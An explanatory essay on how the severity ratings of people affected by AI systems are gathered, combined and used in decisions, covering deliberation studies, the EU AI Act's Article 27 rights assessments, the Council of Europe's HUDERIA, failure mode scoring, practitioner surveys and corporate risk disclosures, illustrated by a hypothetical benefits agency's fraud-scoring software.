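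The researchers tested this on online comments that people rated for toxicity, and found that deliberation helped somewhat. The guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% for the tenth of comments with the most disagreement, and extra context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% for the tenth with the most ambiguity. But when the researchers added context to all the comments, disagreement rose by 3.54%, perhaps because people who understood a comment better also became surer of their own view.

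Discussion can also push ratings away from where people started. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) studied decisions on punitive damages, which a court orders a wrongdoer to pay as punishment. When groups rated on a scale how severe the punishment should be, discussion made high ratings higher and low ratings lower. When groups chose sums of money, discussion tended to raise the amounts and made them more erratic. The researchers think arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

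These judgements were about punishment, not harm, but the agency should expect similar effects. In a group of nine unflagged claimants and one flagged claimant, most people start by rating the label a 2, and discussion could well lower that rating further. In a group of only flagged claimants, nobody would argue against a 5. Who is in each group would then affect the result much as weights do, but less visibly.

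Another argument for deliberation doesn't depend on people agreeing. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) shows mathematically that voting by ranking can pick options that do people almost no good, because a ranking doesn't reveal how much each person has at stake. The problem shrinks if voters give some weight to the common good as well as their own interests, and the paper suggests deliberation as a way to encourage this. An unflagged claimant who has listened to a flagged one might still rate the label 2 for herself but rank it higher when asked what the agency should fix. The agency should therefore ask both questions and keep the individual ratings from before the discussion, so that it can see whose answers changed and in which direction.

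### Reporting groups separately

The agency can also show the ratings side by side instead of combining them, an approach similar to the European Commission's advice not to average across rights. Readers would then see that both groups give the wrongful demand a 4 and that they are three levels apart on the fraud label. The single scores for the label (2.3, 3.5 and 5) don't show that gap.

In *PluriHarms*, personal traits explained so little of the disagreement that separate averages for women and men, or for young and old, would have hidden most of it. Grouping people by their experience of a harm is more promising for the agency, which should report the spread of ratings within each group as well as the average.

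The agency can't decide which reform to fund from separate figures alone, and managers who see several rankings can pick the one that suits their budget. To prevent this, the agency could publish its rule for combining ratings before it collects any. It could then report how the ranking would change under two or three other rules. In the example, it would have to admit that the case for putting the demand ahead of the label depends on how much weight it gives the flagged people's ratings, and explain to them why it didn't give those ratings more.

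## Whether affected people's judgements change decisions

Affected people's severity ratings matter only if they can change a decision, such as whether a system goes into use, which safeguards it gets or what the organisation reports about it. In law and in company practice, the organisation that runs or sells the system makes most of these decisions, and it seldom has to ask the people affected. An agency that does collect ratings, and combines them by a rule it published in advance, can still fund the reform its managers already wanted.

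### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk AI system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-risk AI Systems*, as amended in 2026, applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. The benefits agency would probably have to comply, because the Act classes public authorities' use of AI to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits as high-risk.

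The assessment must describe:

- how the organisation will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- which specific risks of harm those groups face
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including its complaint procedures

Article 27 doesn't require a severity level or a ranking, and it doesn't make the launch depend on the result. The organisation sends the completed form to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, but doesn't need the authority's approval under this article. Under Article 27 alone, the agency could report that its software might cause families to lose their homes, describe its complaints desk and start using the software. It could also rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the software's supplier, which may never have met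 a claimant.

Article 27 does not require organisations to consult anyone. Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, comes closest, stating that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations "where appropriate", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*. A recital helps courts interpret the law but creates no obligation. Recital 93 gives a reason for trusting the organisations themselves: they are "best placed to understand" how they will use a system and know more precisely whom it could affect.

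EU data protection law goes slightly further by requiring organisations to seek, where appropriate, the views of people whose data they process. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form that combines the data protection and rights assessments, includes a heading for these views in its data protection part. The 2026 amendment lets organisations refer to their data protection assessment in the rights assessment instead of repeating it. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the rights assessment to data protection. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, from a centre for non-profit law, is less concerned. ECNL had itself recommended such references, and it welcomes the decision to keep the rights assessment mandatory, which some industry actors had opposed.

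A reference of this kind could bring in claimants' views that the agency would not otherwise have collected, but only their views on the use of data. The agency might learn what claimants think about other offices reading their fraud markers without learning what a wrongful repayment demand does to a family.

Organisations must comply from 2 December 2027. The Commission's AI Office published a draft of the form on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (2026). The draft follows the structure of the list above, which has no item on consultation. A question about whom organisations consulted and what they changed as a result would probably influence them more than the recital does, because they will have to use the final form. Anyone can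 propose such a question in the comments. For a separate trial of the draft, the Commission invited only organisations that will have to fill in the form.

Several groups want more than the law requires. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, calls stakeholder engagement "essential" in fundamental rights impact assessments. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025) calls for active participation and enough transparency to make oversight of the assessments possible. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, says an assessment must inform the decision to use a system, "not merely justify" it afterwards.

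The Commission's ethics note for researchers, by Mantelero, has a section on participation, though, as Rijo points out, it omits the 2026 amendment and its new dates. The note can't create new obligations, so a research team that consults nobody doesn't break a rule by ignoring it. EU texts therefore suggest, but don't require, that organisations covered by Article 27 consult affected people.

### The Council of Europe and the UK

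The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, gives affected people a more definite role. One of its working groups drafted a model in 2021 for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its committee on AI adopted a method called HUDERIA in November 2024. HUDERIA has four parts: analysing the system's context, engaging stakeholders, assessing risks and impacts, and planning how to reduce them.

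In the engagement step, the assessor learns more about the people a system could affect and checks the suspected harms and proposed remedies against what those people know. This step comes before the impact assessment, which considers gravity, scope, reversibility and likelihood, so people's answers can still change a severity level. If an agency consulted claimants only about the final plan, it would already have set the severity levels by then.

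HUDERIA is not binding either, and it lets assessors decide how much engagement is appropriate. It is looser than the procedure that Leslie and colleagues proposed in 2021, which would record any gap between the project team's ratings and affected people's. Under HUDERIA, an assessor who uses the interviews only as background could rate the harm "medium" without disclosing that the claimants had rated it "very high".

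In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions for organisations that damage human rights. Deciding which uses are the most dangerous would partly be a judgement about severity. The committee took oral evidence from academics, campaigners, lawyers, technology firms, regulators and the minister for AI. Its list of these witnesses has no separate category for people harmed by an AI system, though campaigners may have spoken for some of them.

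The committee also disagrees with the reasoning in Recital 93. It found that the organisations that use AI are often not in the best position to identify risks, and that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to them. The recital and the committee are each partly right about the benefits agency. The agency knows that many of its claimants have no savings, while the developer knows, or can find out, how often the software flags honest people. Neither fact shows how a family copes with the consequences, so families would still need to be asked even if the duty moved from one organisation to the other.

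### How a severity score sets priorities in a company

Companies choose which harms to look for as well as how to rate them. In *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026), Domino and Weedon argue that people decide which risks to name, measure and respond to, so a list of risks is never purely objective. They add that companies' own lists often serve operational needs such as complying with regulation.

Engineers have a standard procedure for turning such a list into priorities, called failure mode and effects analysis. They list the ways in which each part of a system can fail, then score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it is likely to occur and for how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number, and they deal with the highest numbers first. Suppose caseworkers at the benefits agency came up with these scores:

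Late payment: 4 × 6 × 4 = 96

Fraud label: 3 × 4 × 7 = 84

The agency would deal with late payments first. If claimants persuaded it to raise the label's severity by a single point, the order would change:

Fraud label: 4 × 4 × 7 = 112

Affected people could have real influence in this procedure if they helped set the severity score. The resulting ranking is also unreliable, because the procedure multiplies scores from ordinal scales as if they were amounts. A harm that rarely occurs can rank low however severe it is.

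Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about this procedure and another one from safety engineering. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They liked the structure but were unsure how to score severity for technologies that nobody had used yet. They also asked how far they should protect the company's interests rather than those of users or society. Without guidance on this, two people could score the severity of the same failure very differently if one was thinking of a lawsuit and the other of the person harmed.

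Many interviewees wanted affected communities to help identify risks when resources permitted. One product manager said it took a lot of resources to find outsiders, bring them up to speed and get them to help. The people who assessed a system did not always have the power to act on what they found, and some companies let product teams choose whether to have a review at all. The interviews took place in the summer of 2022, mostly with staff of large companies in North America, and interviewees got only about a five-minute introduction to each procedure. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the obstacles at that time than of how well the procedures work.

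A later study, *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), covers more fully who gets asked. Kallina, Bohné and Singh first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, such as the UN and Amnesty International, to find out why they recommend involving stakeholders. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, most of them recruited through a paid research platform, and interviewed ten of them. The survey asked mainly about one system each person had worked on, which makes the answers more reliable than general statements of good intentions.

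Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involvement as a way to rebalance decision-making power, but only 11% of the practitioners named giving affected people agency as a reason for involving anyone. More of them wanted to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) or make the product easier to use (48%).

About a third of practitioners (32%) said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it, though a sample of 130 respondents could have been too small to detect a small difference. Benefit claimants are typically affected by fraud-scoring software without using it, so on these figures a company that builds it would probably consult the caseworkers and leave out the claimants.

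Outsiders also came in late, most often through prototype and usability tests, when the system's purpose was already settled. None of the ten interviewees described setting a system's objectives with its users or other affected people.

The researchers conclude that companies use stakeholder involvement mainly to reduce legal, financial and reputational harms. One interviewee, who had found significant risks for a vulnerable group, summed up his managers' response as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". He also reported pressure to get the answers management wanted. That is one person's account, but eight of the ten interviewees saw possible conflicts between their company's commercial interests and what stakeholders might say.

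The researchers estimated, but did not measure, that current practice contributes "very low" amounts to rebalancing decision power. Their sample was mostly male and based in the UK. It may have attracted people who already cared about involving stakeholders, in which case ordinary practice could be worse. The researchers think legal pressure would help, because practitioners who involved people to meet legal requirements ranked this reason highly. They suggest a mandatory assessment at the start of a project, in which a company would report how it agreed on the system's purpose with affected communities. Article 27 falls short of this because it applies to the organisation that uses a system and only requires an assessment before first use.

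### Which harms companies disclose

Companies on US stock markets make another kind of severity judgement when they decide which risks they must publicly disclose to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. A harm to somebody else counts only if it could also hurt the company.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, examined what this standard leaves out. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, and people checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after the event, so they could see whether the company had ever disclosed that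 type of risk.

In half of these cases, it had not done so before the incident or in its next filing. The share varied with the kind of harm and with who suffered it.

| Incidents | Type of risk not disclosed before or after |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 33% |
| Social system harms, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 98% |
| Harm to individuals or organisations | 41% |
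| Harm to groups of people | 53% |
| Harm to society | 78% |

Even when companies disclosed a risk, they often named only themselves as harmed. This was true of the passages matched to 245 (64%) of the 383 disclosed incidents that involved failures or limitations of AI systems. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents.

Experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gave concentration of power one of the four highest mean severity ratings, but companies had left this type of risk out of their filings in 38 of 40 incidents. Both groups could have answered correctly, because the experts were asked about harm to the world and the companies about harm to investors.

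Disclosure has improved for some harms. Before 2024, companies failed to disclose the relevant risk in 85% of incidents that demeaned or stereotyped groups, and since then in only 3%. Allmendinger and colleagues can't tell which event caused the change, because the release of ChatGPT and several new regulations came close together. Disclosure hardly changed for social system harms, such as disinformation. They suggest that people who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain or sue, which makes the harm costly for the company, whereas disinformation rarely gives any one person a claim.

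These figures measure what companies tell investors, not what they do about a harm. The matching was also loose, since a general warning about inaccurate AI could count as disclosure of a specific accident. And the filings cover few of the relevant organisations. Public bodies such as benefits agencies have no investors to inform, and about three quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the SEC.

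### Cases in which a system changed

Allmendinger and colleagues mention some companies that changed their systems after an incident. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. The researchers attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

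Affected people had an influence in the Meta case, because the settlement resolved a lawsuit brought on behalf of users. But a lawsuit establishes whether a company broke the law and what it has to pay, and users didn't have to rate how serious the harm was compared with other harms. The two practitioner studies and the comparison of filings don't trace any change in a system to a severity rating by the people affected.

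Public protest has worked faster. In August 2020, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set A-level grades after the pandemic had stopped the exams. Students protested that they had lost university places because of it, and four days after the results came out, the government let them have their teachers' grades instead. The protests made clear to ministers how serious the students thought the harm was, although nobody had collected severity ratings.

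Few benefit claimants could make themselves heard as the students did. The students all got their results on the same day, knew that a model had set them, and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. They also had parents and schools to speak up for them. A claimant with a secret fraud score has none of these advantages, so the agency would have to ask claimants for their views.

### Who should have the final say

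Officials have good reasons to keep the final decision even after they have asked affected people for their views. Voters, courts and auditors can hold the head of an agency accountable for a bad choice, but not 40 claimants who attended a workshop. Two offices that followed two different panels could also protect people in the same situation unequally. Finally, consultation takes time. If a software fault is sending out wrongful repayment demands, the agency should stop it the same day.

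The argument from speed is convincing for emergencies but weak for new systems, which an organisation normally plans months ahead. Consistent decisions are only as good as the rule that officials apply. The Dutch tax office ruined people by consistently reclaiming a whole year's childcare allowance over a single error. Accountability also came late, since the government resigned only about seven years after the first letters from victims reached the minister.

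Critics usually reply to officials that consultation is empty if it can't influence the decision. The planner Sherry Arnstein argued in 1969 that participation changes nothing for powerless people unless it redistributes power, and she ranked its forms on a ladder from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation near the middle, among the forms she considered token. Consultation can also do harm, because an agency can consult its claimants, keep its original plan, and then claim that they helped shape it.

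This reply justifies giving claimants influence, but not necessarily the final decision. The agency could keep that decision and commit in advance to how it will respond to their ratings. For example, if most people who have experienced a harm rate it "very high", the agency can't put the software into use until it has added a safeguard against that harm or its director has published reasons for going ahead without one. The director would remain accountable and could still overrule the claimants, but would have to do so publicly.

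The agency could also record its own ranking of the harms before consulting anyone, and publish it alongside the final one. An unchanged ranking wouldn't prove that the agency had ignored the claimants, because they may have agreed with it. But if claimants repeatedly disagreed with the agency's initial rankings and it never changed them, they would have good reason to stop responding to its consultations.
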